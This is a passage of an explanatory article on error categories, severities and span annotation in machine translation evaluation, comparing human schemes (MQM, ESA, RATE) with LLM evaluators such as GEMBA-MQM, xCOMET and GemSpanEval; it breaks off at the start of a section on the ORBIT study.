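# Error categories and severities as feedback from LLM translation evaluators

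## What error annotations record that a score does not

In machine translation, an LLM evaluator is a large language model (LLM) that judges translations. Some LLM evaluators return only a number, while others list the errors and give each one's location in the text (the error span), type (the category) and seriousness (the severity). The span, category and severity together make up an error annotation. This format predates LLM evaluators, which imitate the annotations that professional translators have produced since 2021 for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the annual event whose competitions supply most of the field's test data.

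Researchers disagree about how far to trust LLM error annotations. Some think they are already about as good as an expert's, while others think the spans and labels are still wrong too often. A third group thinks the annotations should be judged by whether they improve anything, not by whether they agree with experts. All three groups rely on the same few annotation schemes and measures.

### Judging by a single score

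For a long time people judged translations by scores or rankings alone. According to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), WMT began in 2006 with ratings for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency (how well the text reads), then had annotators rank competing translations, and in 2017 moved to Direct Assessment, a single rating from 0 to 100. Most automatic metrics also give a single score, including COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings.

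A single score may be enough to decide which of two systems is better. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate the same translations on a 0–6 scale and, separately, by marking errors. The two methods produced mostly the same ranking of systems. They agreed much less on individual segments, the units of text that an annotator judges at one time, which range from a sentence to several paragraphs. The rank correlation for segments was about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical order.

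Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Devil is in the Errors* that a low score does not show which words caused it, so a user who wants to improve the translation cannot tell what to correct. The score is also hard to check. If a metric gives a good translation 40 out of 100, nobody can see what lowered the score or prevent the metric from making the same mistake again.

Freitag and colleagues argue that every score rests on an implicit list of errors. The rater notices errors and takes off points for them, but writes down only the total. Error annotation records each error and its severity.

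### MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two European Union research projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. Strictly speaking it is a kit for building annotation schemes, with a large catalogue of possible errors from which each user picks. The version that matters here is the one Freitag and colleagues cut down for WMT. Annotators read each segment in its document, next to the source text, highlight every error and assign it to one of these categories:

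- Accuracy: addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text.
- Fluency: punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, garbled characters.
- Terminology: a term that does not suit the context, or inconsistent use of terms.
- Style: awkward phrasing.
- Locale convention: the wrong format for addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers or times.

There are also categories for "other" errors, for mistakes in the source text, and for non-translation, used when a segment is so garbled that picking out separate errors would be pointless. An annotator who marks a non-translation applies it to the whole segment and marks no other errors there.

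Annotators choose the severity separately from the category. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A reader would notice a minor error but not be misled by it. The neutral level is for personal preferences and carries no penalty. Many MQM schemes have a critical level above major, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends heavily on the translation's purpose.

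A fixed formula then turns the annotations into a score:

penalty = 25 × non-translations + 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A segment's penalty runs from 0 to 25, and lower is better. The maximum is 25 because annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst five if there are more. If several people annotate the same segment, its penalty is the average of theirs. A system's score is the average over its segments. Some researchers negate the score so that higher is better.

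Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors on pragmatic grounds. They kept minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and resampled their data to see how each weight affected the ranking of systems. A weight of 5 gave the best compromise between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. It is not based on a measurement of how much more harm a major error does than a minor one. Minor punctuation errors got a weight of 0.1 because they rarely affect meaning and software can fix them easily. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error and gets a weight of 5.

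An invented example shows what information the formula discards. The source is two German segments: *Die Ärztin riet ihm, das Medikament sofort abzusetzen. Er befolgte den Rat, und nach zwei Wochen ging es ihm besser.* A good translation would be "The doctor advised him to stop the medicine immediately. He followed the advice, and after two weeks he felt better." Two worse translations follow.

Translation A: "The doctor advised him to take the medicine immediately. He followed the advice and after two week he felt better."

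Translation B: "The doctor gave him the counsel of ceasing the medicament with immediacy. He acted upon the advice given and after the elapse of two weeks his state was a better one."

| Translation | Marked span | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| A | week | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| A | missing comma before "and" | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
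| B | gave him the counsel of | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| B | ceasing the medicament | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| B | with immediacy | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| B | acted upon the advice given | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| B | the elapse of | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| B | his state was a better one | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| B | missing comma before "and" | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

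Both total 6.1 penalty points, or 3.05 per segment. (B's seven errors would exceed the limit if the whole passage were one segment, but here they fall three and four.)

The two translations need almost entirely different repairs, which the table shows but the total of 6.1 does not. Translation A urgently needs one verb changed, and less urgently a plural and a comma. Whoever corrects the verb has to read German or have the source explained, because "advised him to take the medicine" is good English and a proofreader would not notice the error. Translation B needs rewriting nearly from end to end, but an English editor could do that without seeing the source, and a patient who only wanted the instructions could use it as it stands.

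When one stretch of text contains several errors, annotators record only the most severe. If the severities are equal, they record whichever category comes first in the scheme's list. Accuracy is first, so the category counts tilt slightly towards it. Category and severity are also quite strongly correlated in practice. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, annotators rated 24% of accuracy errors as major but only 2% of fluency errors. For Chinese–English the figures were 69% and 11%. If an error is major, it is therefore fairly safe to guess that it concerns meaning.

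### ESA, and why WMT mostly gave up categories

MQM is expensive because it needs annotators who know the category system. Kocmi and colleagues paid theirs double the hourly wage of other translators, and for many smaller languages such people are hard to find at any price. Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the spans and the major and minor severities but drops the categories. After marking the errors in a segment, annotators score it themselves on a scale from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect"). The idea is that people who have just marked the errors, and can still see them, will score more carefully than people who score the segment without marking errors first.

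To test this, Kocmi and colleagues had separate groups annotate English–German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Annotators' median times per segment averaged 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both methods ordered about 95% of system pairs the same way as WMT's earlier, more thorough MQM annotation. So for ranking systems, the categories had added time and expense but little benefit.

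The direct score also solves a problem with the MQM formula, which adds up penalties without regard to length. A text with two major errors loses 10 points. If the text is repeated, errors included, it loses 20, though the quality has not changed. That hardly mattered while WMT evaluated single sentences, but it matters for paragraphs. When Kocmi and colleagues computed an MQM-style penalty from the ESA spans, the resulting ranking agreed less well with WMT's than the ranking from the annotators' own scores did. To check the old weights, they also looked for the ratio of major to minor penalties that best matched the annotators' scores. They found a ratio of 4.8 to 1, close to the 5 to 1 that Freitag and colleagues had reached by a different method.

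ESA does not record error types. Kocmi and colleagues accept this because the goal is "evaluation and not diagnosis", and they note that someone can always classify the marked errors afterwards. In the medicine example, an ESA annotation would still show that one translation has one major and two minor errors and the other has seven minor ones, but not that six of those seven are matters of style.

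ESA drops error categories but in effect keeps one, omission. An omission leaves no words in the translation to highlight, so annotators click a special "missing" tag at the end of the segment. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) also had to make an exception for omission. They simplified MQM to its main categories for use with LLMs, then had to add omission back because GPT-4o found no omissions until they gave it an example.

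WMT has since made ESA its usual method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was used for every language pair that people evaluated except English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, which were evaluated with MQM. To check an LLM evaluator's category labels, researchers need gold annotations (the human annotations they compare it with) that include categories, and the newest ones for most language pairs don't. Accordingly, the error-detection task that WMT (2025) set for automatic evaluators required only spans and severities.

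### RATE

A more recent scheme requires more from annotators than ESA does. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, agree that MQM's catalogue is unwieldy. They count 36 subcategories in its core version and about 200 in its full version, some overlapping and some oddly placed. But they think ESA discards too much, and that two severity levels are too coarse now that the best systems mostly make small mistakes.

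The RATE scheme has ten error categories plus "other". Four concern meaning: mistranslation, undertranslation (too vague, or left in the source language), overtranslation (too specific, or with something added) and omission. Six concern form: grammar, fluency, style, inconsistency, named entities, and text that should have stayed untranslated. Terminology is no longer a separate category, on the grounds that a wrong term either distorts the meaning, which makes it a mistranslation, or belongs in another category.

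Annotators rate the severity of each error from 1, for something many translators would not call an error, to 5, for a critical error. They then give two scores out of 100, one for accuracy and one for fluency. The RATE Score is the sum of the severities, so lower is better. To compare with older results, Popov and colleagues ignore severity 1, count 2 and 3 as minor errors with a weight of 1, and count 4 and 5 as major errors with a weight of 5.

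They tried RATE on English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, seven by machine and one by a human, with 13 professional translators as annotators. The two final scores produced different rankings:

| Translation | Accuracy (rank) | Fluency (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 (1) | 84.08 (2) |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 (2) | 78.80 (5) |
| Human translator | 80.81 (3) | 87.08 (1) |
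| GPT-4 | 78.12 (4) | 74.81 (7) |
| Unbabel Tower 70B | 76.06 (5) | 81.05 (4) |
| Yandex | 73.87 (6) | 82.82 (3) |
| ONLINE-G | 71.48 (7) | 77.26 (6) |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.36 (8) | 68.98 (8) |

GPT-4 and Yandex have similar averages across accuracy and fluency (76.5 and 78.3), but one translates more faithfully and the other writes better Russian. (Most of the researchers work at Yandex.) The two scores also follow the error labels as one would hope. Segments with more mistranslations had lower accuracy scores, with a rank correlation of −0.62. Fluency errors correlated strongly with lower fluency scores (−0.65) but only weakly with lower accuracy scores (−0.18).

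The RATE annotators marked 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's ESA annotators had marked 0.65 on the same material. Another group, which used plain ESA but had more time and stricter language requirements than WMT's annotators, marked 3.34. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from who annotates and how long they take. The RATE group spent a median of over six minutes on each segment. Since no group tried both schemes, the study cannot cleanly separate the scheme's effect from that of the annotators and their time.

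Even with finer severities, a single total can hide a serious error. If the mistranslation in the medicine example gets a 5 and every other error gets a 2, which fits RATE's guidelines, translation A scores 9 and translation B scores 14. Translation A then has the better RATE Score, even though it tells a patient to take a medicine he should stop taking. The separate accuracy and fluency scores would reveal the problem, and so would the annotations.

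### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers mostly use three measures to compare an LLM evaluator's error annotations with gold annotations. Precision is the share of the errors marked by the evaluator that are also in the gold annotations. Recall is the share of the gold errors that the evaluator marked. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

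Suppose the gold annotations of a text contain five errors, and an evaluator marks eight, four of which match. Its precision is 4/8, or 0.50, its recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.62. A second evaluator marks only two errors, both of which match, so its precision is 1.00, its recall 0.40 and its F1 0.57. The F1 scores are similar, but half of the first evaluator's marks are false alarms, while the second evaluator misses three of the five errors.

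Precision and recall depend on what counts as a match, and researchers use several rules. An evaluator can mark the right words but label a major error as minor, or a style error as a mistranslation, so Wang and colleagues calculate separate F1 values for spans, severities and error types. Precision is also reliable only if the gold annotations are complete, which is doubtful because human annotators differ so much. Only 21% of the errors that the RATE translators marked were also in WMT's own annotations, so these careful professionals would have a precision of about 0.21 if WMT's annotations were used as gold.

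### What people do with the annotations

Developers can diagnose a translation model by collecting error annotations over hundreds of segments and seeing which categories account for the penalty points. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, a system from Tohoku University and its partners lost 1.19 points per segment to accuracy errors and 0.30 to fluency errors, while another called eTranslation lost 1.48 and 0.25. Tohoku's system had the better total, even though eTranslation's German was more fluent. Human translators did better than the machines in nearly every category but lost more points for adding things that were not in the source. This kind of diagnosis depends heavily on the categories being right. A fair number of random mistakes does little harm, since they tend to average out, but a consistent bias does not. If an evaluator labels every awkward phrase a mistranslation,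 developers will work on accuracy when the problem is fluency.

When annotations are used to correct a single translation, mistakes in them do not average out, and a falsely marked span can lead an editor to spoil a good phrase. WMT (2025) ran a task of this kind, in which participants received a machine translation with its errors marked and had to repair it with as few changes as possible. The category of an error matters less here, because a competent editor who knows where to look can usually see what is wrong. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason why so many studies keep spans and severities but omit categories.

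Annotations can also serve as training material for a translation model. A low score for a whole sentence penalizes every word in it, including the correct "The doctor advised him" as well as the error "take". Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, instead train a model to make the marked spans less likely and to keep producing the good words that come before the first error. They weight errors by severity, using WMT's weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The category affects the weight only for minor punctuation errors, which have a weight of 0.1.

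## How an LLM marks and labels translation errors

The first LLM evaluators to annotate errors in the MQM style appeared in 2023, and most later ones are variations on them. At Microsoft, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation, a method they called GEMBA-MQM. At Google, Fernandes and colleagues did much the same with PaLM-2 and called the method AutoMQM. Both teams relied on instructions and a few examples instead of training a model for the task. GEMBA-MQM is reference-free, meaning the model gets only the source and the translation, with no human translation to compare against. AutoMQM works with or without a human translation.

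### One evaluation, step by step

The prompt begins with instructions, a list of categories and definitions of the severities. Kocmi and Federmann used nearly the same categories as WMT's human annotators but restored the critical level, which WMT's version of MQM lacks. In their wording, critical errors inhibit comprehension, major errors disrupt the flow but leave the text understandable, and minor errors neither disrupt the flow nor hinder comprehension.

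These definitions work poorly for serious errors that read well. In the medicine example, the doctor had told the patient to stop taking the medicine, but the translation says "The doctor advised him to take the medicine immediately". That sentence is easy to understand and flows perfectly, so the prompt's definitions, taken literally, make the error minor. The prompt used by Fernandes and colleagues defines major errors as actual translation or grammar errors, and minor ones as small imperfections and matters of opinion. Under those definitions "take" is a major error, but so is "two week", which a WMT annotator would probably call minor.

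The categories listed in the prompt also affect which errors an LLM marks and how it labels them. When Kocmi and Federmann tried their prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 15 languages, the model assigned 32% of all errors to locale convention, the category for wrongly formatted items such as dates and currencies. Many were not errors. In one case the model marked "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an entrance fee, possibly because Czechs pay in crowns. Kocmi and Federmann removed the category from the prompt. About half of the locale errors then appeared under other labels and the other half disappeared, while terminology errors rose from 1% of the total to 14%. The translations had not changed, so anyone using these counts to diagnose problems in them would have reached a different conclusion with each prompt.

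Example annotations follow the instructions. GEMBA-MQM has three, presented as earlier requests that the model has already answered correctly. In the first, the German translation of a customer service message contains the stray English word "involvement" (major, mistranslation), leaves out "the account holder" (major, omission), and has a wrong verb form and an overly familiar pronoun (both minor). The other two are English–Czech and Chinese–English. The examples partly make up for shortcomings in the severity definitions. The Czech one, for instance, counts the omission of "the stop-start" as major, though a Czech reader would not notice anything missing.

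Kocmi and Federmann use the same three examples for every language pair, so the method needs no annotated data for a new language. They chose this to cover more languages, though they expected tailored examples to work better. Fernandes and colleagues tailored theirs by sampling from WMT's 2021 annotations for the same language pair, with a filter to balance major and minor errors and vary the categories. This limited them to English–German and Chinese–English, the pairs they had such data for. Examples were essential at the time. Without any, PaLM-2's output tended to be uninformative or difficult to parse, and adding examples, up to about four, made its scores agree better with human scores.

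The model then lists the errors. For the medicine sentence, a good GEMBA-MQM answer would have "no-error" under critical, "accuracy/mistranslation – 'take'" under major, and "no-error" under minor. A program reads this list and adds 25 penalty points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for each minor one, so the sentence gets 5. AutoMQM uses 5 for major errors and 1 for minor ones. The model doesn't give a score in either method.

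In WMT's 2023 evaluation, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 put 96.5% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as the human annotators did, more than any other metric. AutoMQM helped the larger of two PaLM-2 models, but the smaller one gained little. With the larger model and no reference translation, the correlation with human scores for Chinese–English segments was 0.25 when the model gave a score directly and 0.43 when the score came from its list of errors.

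A model can score translations well without marking the error spans accurately. Kocmi and Federmann tested only the scores. Fernandes and colleagues also checked the spans, and found that PaLM-2 marked over half of the words in major errors but also many words outside them. The larger model's spans averaged about five words, compared with two for the human annotators.

### What has changed since 2023

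GEMBA-MQM's prompt suits GPT-4 in particular. Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, ran it at Netflix with a range of other models on WMT's 2022 data. GPT-4 orders 89.8% of system pairs correctly on that data, compared with 86.1% for the newer GPT-4o. They found that about 10% of GPT-4's answers broke the expected format, for example by skipping a severity level, compared with 85% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The program that reads such answers has to rely on assumptions about what they mean, and Jawade and Wolfe could raise or lower the results noticeably by changing only that program.

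Newer evaluators therefore mostly use a fixed format, usually JSON, a standard way of writing structured data. This can raise scores a lot. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, tested GEMBA's prompt on error spans and got an average F1 of 2.7. From here on, F1 is out of 100, as in most of these studies. The model's answers often included explanations that their program could not parse. When they told the model to output only strict JSON, F1 rose to 16.5.

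Strict formats can make LLM evaluators less accurate, and they don't prevent every failure. In Jawade and Wolfe's tests, GPT-4o's accuracy in ranking systems fell from 85.9% with free text to 82.5% with JSON, and Gemma 3 27B's fell from 86.9% to 85.0%. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used guided decoding, which blocks any output that would break the format. They still had to drop 1.1% to 7.3% of segments, depending on the dataset, because at least one of their four models returned nothing usable.

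Example annotations have become less important. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple left them out because they did not improve agreement with human annotators. Instructions still make a difference. Yeom and colleagues told OpenAI's o3 to mark an error only when confident and to tag as few words as possible. This raised precision from 22.0 to 27.3, lowered recall from 38.2 to 32.3, and slightly increased F1. The user's instructions therefore partly determine how many errors an LLM evaluator finds.

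The reasoning model o3 writes out intermediate steps before answering. With Jawade and Wolfe's revised prompt, it ordered 92.3% of system pairs correctly, the best result in their study. When comparing translations of the same segment, it was correct 56.1% of the time, no better than GPT-4 with the original prompt (56.7%).

GEMBA-MQM V2, a successor to GEMBA-MQM, shows the model the whole document, uses JSON for input and output, and averages the scores of ten separate runs, since an LLM can give a different answer each time. That makes it expensive. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) adapted its prompt for open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Their version asks for a score, the errors, a correction for each error and a corrected version of the whole segment, all at once.

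### Finding the marked words

To compute a score, a program only needs to count errors. To highlight them for an editor or compare them with gold annotations, it has to know exactly where they are, and LLMs are surprisingly bad at this. Yeom and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to indicate a span. Take the medicine sentence again:

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Quoted text | "take" |
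| Character positions | 27 to 30 |
| Inline tags | The doctor advised him to `<v0>take</v0>` the medicine immediately. |

Character positions are an unreliable way for an LLM to mark errors, because it processes text in tokens, usually chunks of several characters, and has no direct way of counting characters. Almaghout and colleagues asked their models for both the positions and the quoted words. For every model, on both MQM and ESA data, at least 80% of the spans given by the positions did not match the quoted words. Relying on the positions would have meant comparing human annotations with more or less arbitrary stretches of text.

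Their remedy was to ignore the positions, search the text for the quoted words and take the first match. This can pick the wrong place when the words occur more than once. In GEMBA-MQM's first example, the verb form marked as wrong, "wäre", appears twice in the German translation. Yeom and colleagues tagged the first one when they converted the example. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) found in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that 21% of the error spans human annotators marked in WMT's 2024 English–German data occurred more than once. Many of these were punctuation marks or short common words.

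Juraska and colleagues trained their model to add context when the quoted error occurs more than once. The model quotes the error and then a longer stretch containing it, extended in both directions word by word (or character by character in Chinese and Japanese) until the stretch occurs only once. This resolves the ambiguity but raised F1 by only 0.08 points, because the measure counts characters and the ambiguous spans, though about a fifth of the total, held only 5% of the characters. The added context is more useful than that figure suggests to an editor who wants to know which of four commas is wrong.

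Text search also fails when the quoted words are not in the translation. Guttmann and colleagues discard such errors. If the model lists the same error under several severities, they keep only the most severe entry. These two steps removed 4–7% of the entries from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 13–18% of those from Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from Alibaba, they removed 37–50%, depending on the language pair.

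With inline tags there is nothing to search for. The model copies out the translation, puts numbered tags around each error, and then gives a severity and category for each number. An empty pair of tags shows where something is missing, which neither of the other formats can do easily. Yeom and colleagues compared all three with otherwise identical prompts, on translations from English into six languages from WMT's 2024 data. They scored the overlap in characters, with half credit for a span with the wrong severity:

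| Model | F1, quoted text | F1, character positions | F1, inline tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| o4-mini | 17.4 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 13.5 | 20.0 |

Tags helped the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but not GPT-4.1. Yeom and colleagues think tagging helps because the model has to mark the errors before it classifies them, as human annotators do. If so, the format changes which errors the model finds, as well as where a program locates them. Better location is probably not the main reason for the seven-point gap, since resolving ambiguous quotations raised the score by only 0.08 points in Juraska and colleagues' work.

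The table also qualifies the Apple result. Positions did better than quotations with o3, so it must have got a fair number of positions roughly right. Almaghout and colleagues turned reasoning off or down for their three open models, and most of their texts were long, which makes counting harder. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed with its default settings, so it would be unwise to trust any model's positions without checking them against the quoted words.

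Tagging has drawbacks too, because the model has to reproduce the whole translation, mistakes included. If it corrects anything while copying, the tags no longer match the original translation. Tagging also costs more, about $3.50 per 1,000 segments with o3 at September 2025 prices.

### Evaluators trained on human annotations

The alternative to prompting a general model is to train one on WMT's annotations. The best-known evaluator of this kind is xCOMET, published in 2024. It takes the translation, the source and, if there is one, a reference, and labels each token of the translation as having no error or an error of a certain severity. Neighbouring tokens with an error label form a span. A separate part of the network predicts a score for the whole segment. Because xCOMET labels tokens rather than writing out the errors, it cannot quote words that are not in the translation or leave their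 position unclear. But it has no labels for categories, so its output does not distinguish a mistranslation from a grammar mistake.

GemSpanEval, which Juraska and colleagues built at Google, writes a list of errors instead. They trained Gemma 3 27B on WMT's MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023 to output each error's text, severity and category in JSON. On the 2024 data, its average F1 for finding error spans was 20.3, against 20.5 for the largest version of xCOMET, both using reference translations. xCOMET was better for English–German, and GemSpanEval was slightly better for English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. GemSpanEval therefore adds categories while finding spans about as well, though the test did not measure whether the categories were right.

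The effect of the training is less clear. For Japanese–Chinese, Gemma 3 without this training scored 28.4, better than either trained evaluator. Juraska and colleagues suggest that the task depends heavily on the annotators' habits, which differ between years and languages. A model that has learned how annotators marked errors in 2020–2023 may be worse at predicting how they marked them in 2024.

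### Training without human annotations

If human annotations are that inconsistent, a model might do as well without them. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) tested this in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* with a method they call iterative MBR distillation. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) is a rule for choosing the output that is, on average, most similar to the others, on the theory that a model's mistakes vary more than its correct answers.

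They started with Qwen3-30B, an open general-purpose model, and some 190,000 source–translation pairs without annotations. For each pair the model generated 256 candidate annotations. Each candidate then got a score:

score(E) = average of u(E, E′) over all 256 candidates E′

Here u measures how much two annotations overlap, using a variant of F1 called SoftF1 that can handle annotations with no errors. Suppose most candidates for the medicine sentence mark "take" as a major error, a few mark "immediately", and one marks the entire sentence. A candidate that marks only "take" scores highest because it overlaps with most of the others. Lyu and colleagues trained the model to produce the highest-scoring annotation and, in some variants, to avoid the lowest-scoring one. They then had the improved model generate new candidates and repeated the process.

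For comparison they trained the same model on the same pairs with WMT's human annotations. The table shows the results for WMT's 2024 MQM data, averaged over three language pairs, with the same kind of training (supervised fine-tuning) in both cases:

| Evaluator | Ranking of systems | Ranking of segments | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 85.1 | 51.8 | 39.6 |
| Trained on human annotations | 82.6 | 57.1 | 45.4 |
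| Trained on its own, two rounds | 86.2 | 56.4 | 56.0 |

(The rankings are percentages of agreement with people. The F1 values are not comparable with Google's. xCOMET gets 30.2 here and 20.5 there on the 2024 data, so the two teams must compute F1 differently.)

The model trained on its own annotations was clearly better at finding spans and ranking systems, and about as good at ranking segments. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage on spans may be artificial, because they both trained and tested the model for overlap. That cannot explain why it ranked systems better. They also tried only one model and one year's data.

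The untrained model marked about as many major errors as minor ones, while the human annotators marked 0.58 major errors for each minor one. After two rounds of a related type of training, the model's ratio was 0.63, although it had never seen a human annotation. Apparently, harsh judgements were often one-off, and the consensus filtered them out. But this model still marked 45% more errors in total than the annotators did, whereas the model trained on human annotations marked 30% fewer. A consensus does not correct mistakes that a model makes consistently. The results stopped improving after a third round, and by then the candidates were so similar that choosing between them made little difference.

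Jawade and Wolfe had a jury of large reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, annotate the same translations. They kept only the translations for which all the resulting MQM scores were identical, about 99,000 from a pool of 3 million. Another LLM merged the jury's annotations into a single list for each translation, and small Gemma models learned to reproduce these lists.

This improved Gemma 3 12B, whose accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.0% in ranking systems and from 52.6% to 55.0% in ranking segments. Filtering the data by jury agreement also helped. In a smaller run with 20,000 examples, segment accuracy was 53.5% when the data included only cases with full agreement and 51.2% when it also included cases on which the jury largely disagreed. The effect on Gemma 3 4B is unclear because Jawade and Wolfe report two system accuracies for the untrained model, 86.5% and 76.3%, with what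 appears to be the same prompt. The trained model scored 82.5%, which is lower than the first figure but higher than the second.

Two jurors can give a translation the same score but mark different errors, because different errors can add up to the same penalty. Jurors are also most likely to give identical scores when a translation has few errors or none, so the filter may remove the harder cases, a risk that Jawade and Wolfe mention. Jawade and Wolfe tested only the scores, so it is unknown whether the small model's spans and categories improved. Lyu and colleagues did test spans, but they didn't use their model's category labels to choose the training data or in the evaluation.

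### Choosing which errors to look for

GEMBA-MQM gives the model the same list of categories for every translation. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric-as-Experts* that a long list leads a model to find more of the real errors but also to mark more false ones. They gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of a large set of MQM subtypes with every Chinese–English translation in WMT's 2023 data. Recall was 76.5 and precision was 10.9, for an F1 of 19.1. Without the descriptions, recall fell to 53.6, but precision rose to 18.2 and F1 to 27.2.

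Their solution is to assemble a separate list, or rubric, for each translation. The rubric is not free text that a model makes up, but a selection from MQM's existing subtypes. Small classifiers trained on WMT data make the selection in stages:

1. One classifier decides whether the translation is probably correct. If so, evaluation stops there.
2. Another picks up to three of seven main categories, such as accuracy or terminology.
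3. The evaluator looks for errors with a short list of subtypes from those categories.
4. A further classifier decides whether that was enough. If not, the evaluator tries again with a longer list.

| Qwen3-8B, WMT 2023 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, no rubric | 18.2 | 53.6 | 27.2 |
| Chinese–English, selected rubric | 22.3 | 69.8 | 33.8 |
| English–German, no rubric | 19.2 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
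| English–German, selected rubric | 22.7 | 60.2 | 32.9 |

These figures are again computed over words, not categories. The gains are substantial, but they come from the whole procedure, including the first classifier, which lets the evaluator skip many translations that have no errors. That classifier wrongly passed about 6% of the faulty Chinese–English translations. When Qwen3-8B chose its own categories, without trained classifiers, F1 was 29.9 for Chinese–English and 20.9 for English–German, the latter slightly worse than with no rubric. The method therefore needs human annotations, at least to train its classifiers.

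One example shows the trade-off between recall and precision. A Chinese sentence about the cultural backgrounds of China and the West was translated as "the cultural context of the Midwest", with several other mistakes later in the translation. With no rubric, the model marked only the core mistranslation, which made up a ninth of the words in the gold annotations. With a medium-sized rubric, recall was 78% and precision was 88%. With the full rubric, the model marked everything in the gold annotations, but more than two thirds of what it marked was not in them.

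Another approach divides the categories among several copies of an LLM. In *M-MAD* (2024), each agent (an LLM with its own instructions) looks for one category of error and gives the errors' spans, subtypes and severities. If it finds any, two more agents debate the findings, one defending them and the other opposing them. A final judge removes duplicates from the results for all the categories and produces an overall evaluation. The paper reports that this method outperforms other LLM judges and comes close to the best trained metrics. However, each segment requires many calls to the model, so the method costs much more than a single prompt.

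### Whether the annotations explain the score

GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM compute a score by adding up the penalties for the errors they list, so the list explains the score, at least arithmetically. A user who thinks one of the errors is a false alarm can delete it and see how the score changes. The explanation is only as good as the annotations, but if the model has wrongly marked a good phrase as a major error, the user can see why the score is wrong.

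Averaging weakens the connection between a score and the errors listed. GEMBA-MQM V2 averages its score over ten runs. Each run produces its own list of errors, and the lists may disagree, so no single list accounts for the final score. The same is true of the jury scores that Jawade and Wolfe get by averaging several reasoning models.

When a model predicts the score separately from the error spans, the two may not be firmly connected. xCOMET produces both, and Lyu and colleagues tested how closely each matches human rankings of translation systems. With references, the predicted score reached 84.4% agreement, while a score computed from the spans reached 75.7%. Without references, the figures were 82.5% and 68.8%. The predicted score must therefore reflect something about the translations that the spans leave out. This makes it the better score, but a user who looks at the spans to find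 out why a translation scored badly may not find the reason there.

Guttmann and colleagues' evaluator writes the score and the errors in the same answer, so one can influence the other, but they don't have to match. For example, their filter deleted up to half of the entries in Qwen3-VL-30B's error lists after the model had already given its score. Guttmann and colleagues say the relationship between scores and errors needs further study.

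With human ESA annotators, too, separate scores ranked systems better than penalties computed from the marked spans. People can give weight to problems they did not mark, such as a generally clumsy style, and perhaps LLMs do too. A developer who only wants to rank systems can use the separate score without knowing whether it reflects unmarked problems, but one who wants to know what to fix is safer with a score computed from the errors. Even if that score is somewhat less accurate, every point in it comes from a marked error that someone can check.

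## The view that LLM annotations already match experts

Researchers who trust LLM error annotations point out that experts disagree with each other. When two professional translators annotate the same text, one marks many errors that the other doesn't, so no evaluator could agree fully with both. These researchers argue that an LLM should be judged by whether it agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does.

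They also attribute LLMs' poor results in some studies to weak models or poor instructions. When Popov and colleagues introduced RATE, they found that xCOMET and GPT-4o with GEMBA-MQM's prompt covered only 33–44% of the errors their translators had marked, compared with 52% for people using ESA. But those translators had been trained with examples of every category, while GPT-4o had only the prompt. Almaghout and colleagues found that people mostly agreed with each other on error spans significantly better than LLMs agreed with people, but they used Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, with no examples in the prompt. A stronger model with better instructions might have done as well as the people.

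### The ORBIT study

The best evidence that LLM annotations can match experts' comes from ORBIT, an evaluator that Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), nearly all at Yandex, present in *Beyond Prompts*. They used 600 Russian translations, two for each of 300 English passages from WMT's 2024 and 2025 data. Most of the translations were good. The translators included GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and human professionals, and the researchers favoured passages whose two translations differed subtly in quality.

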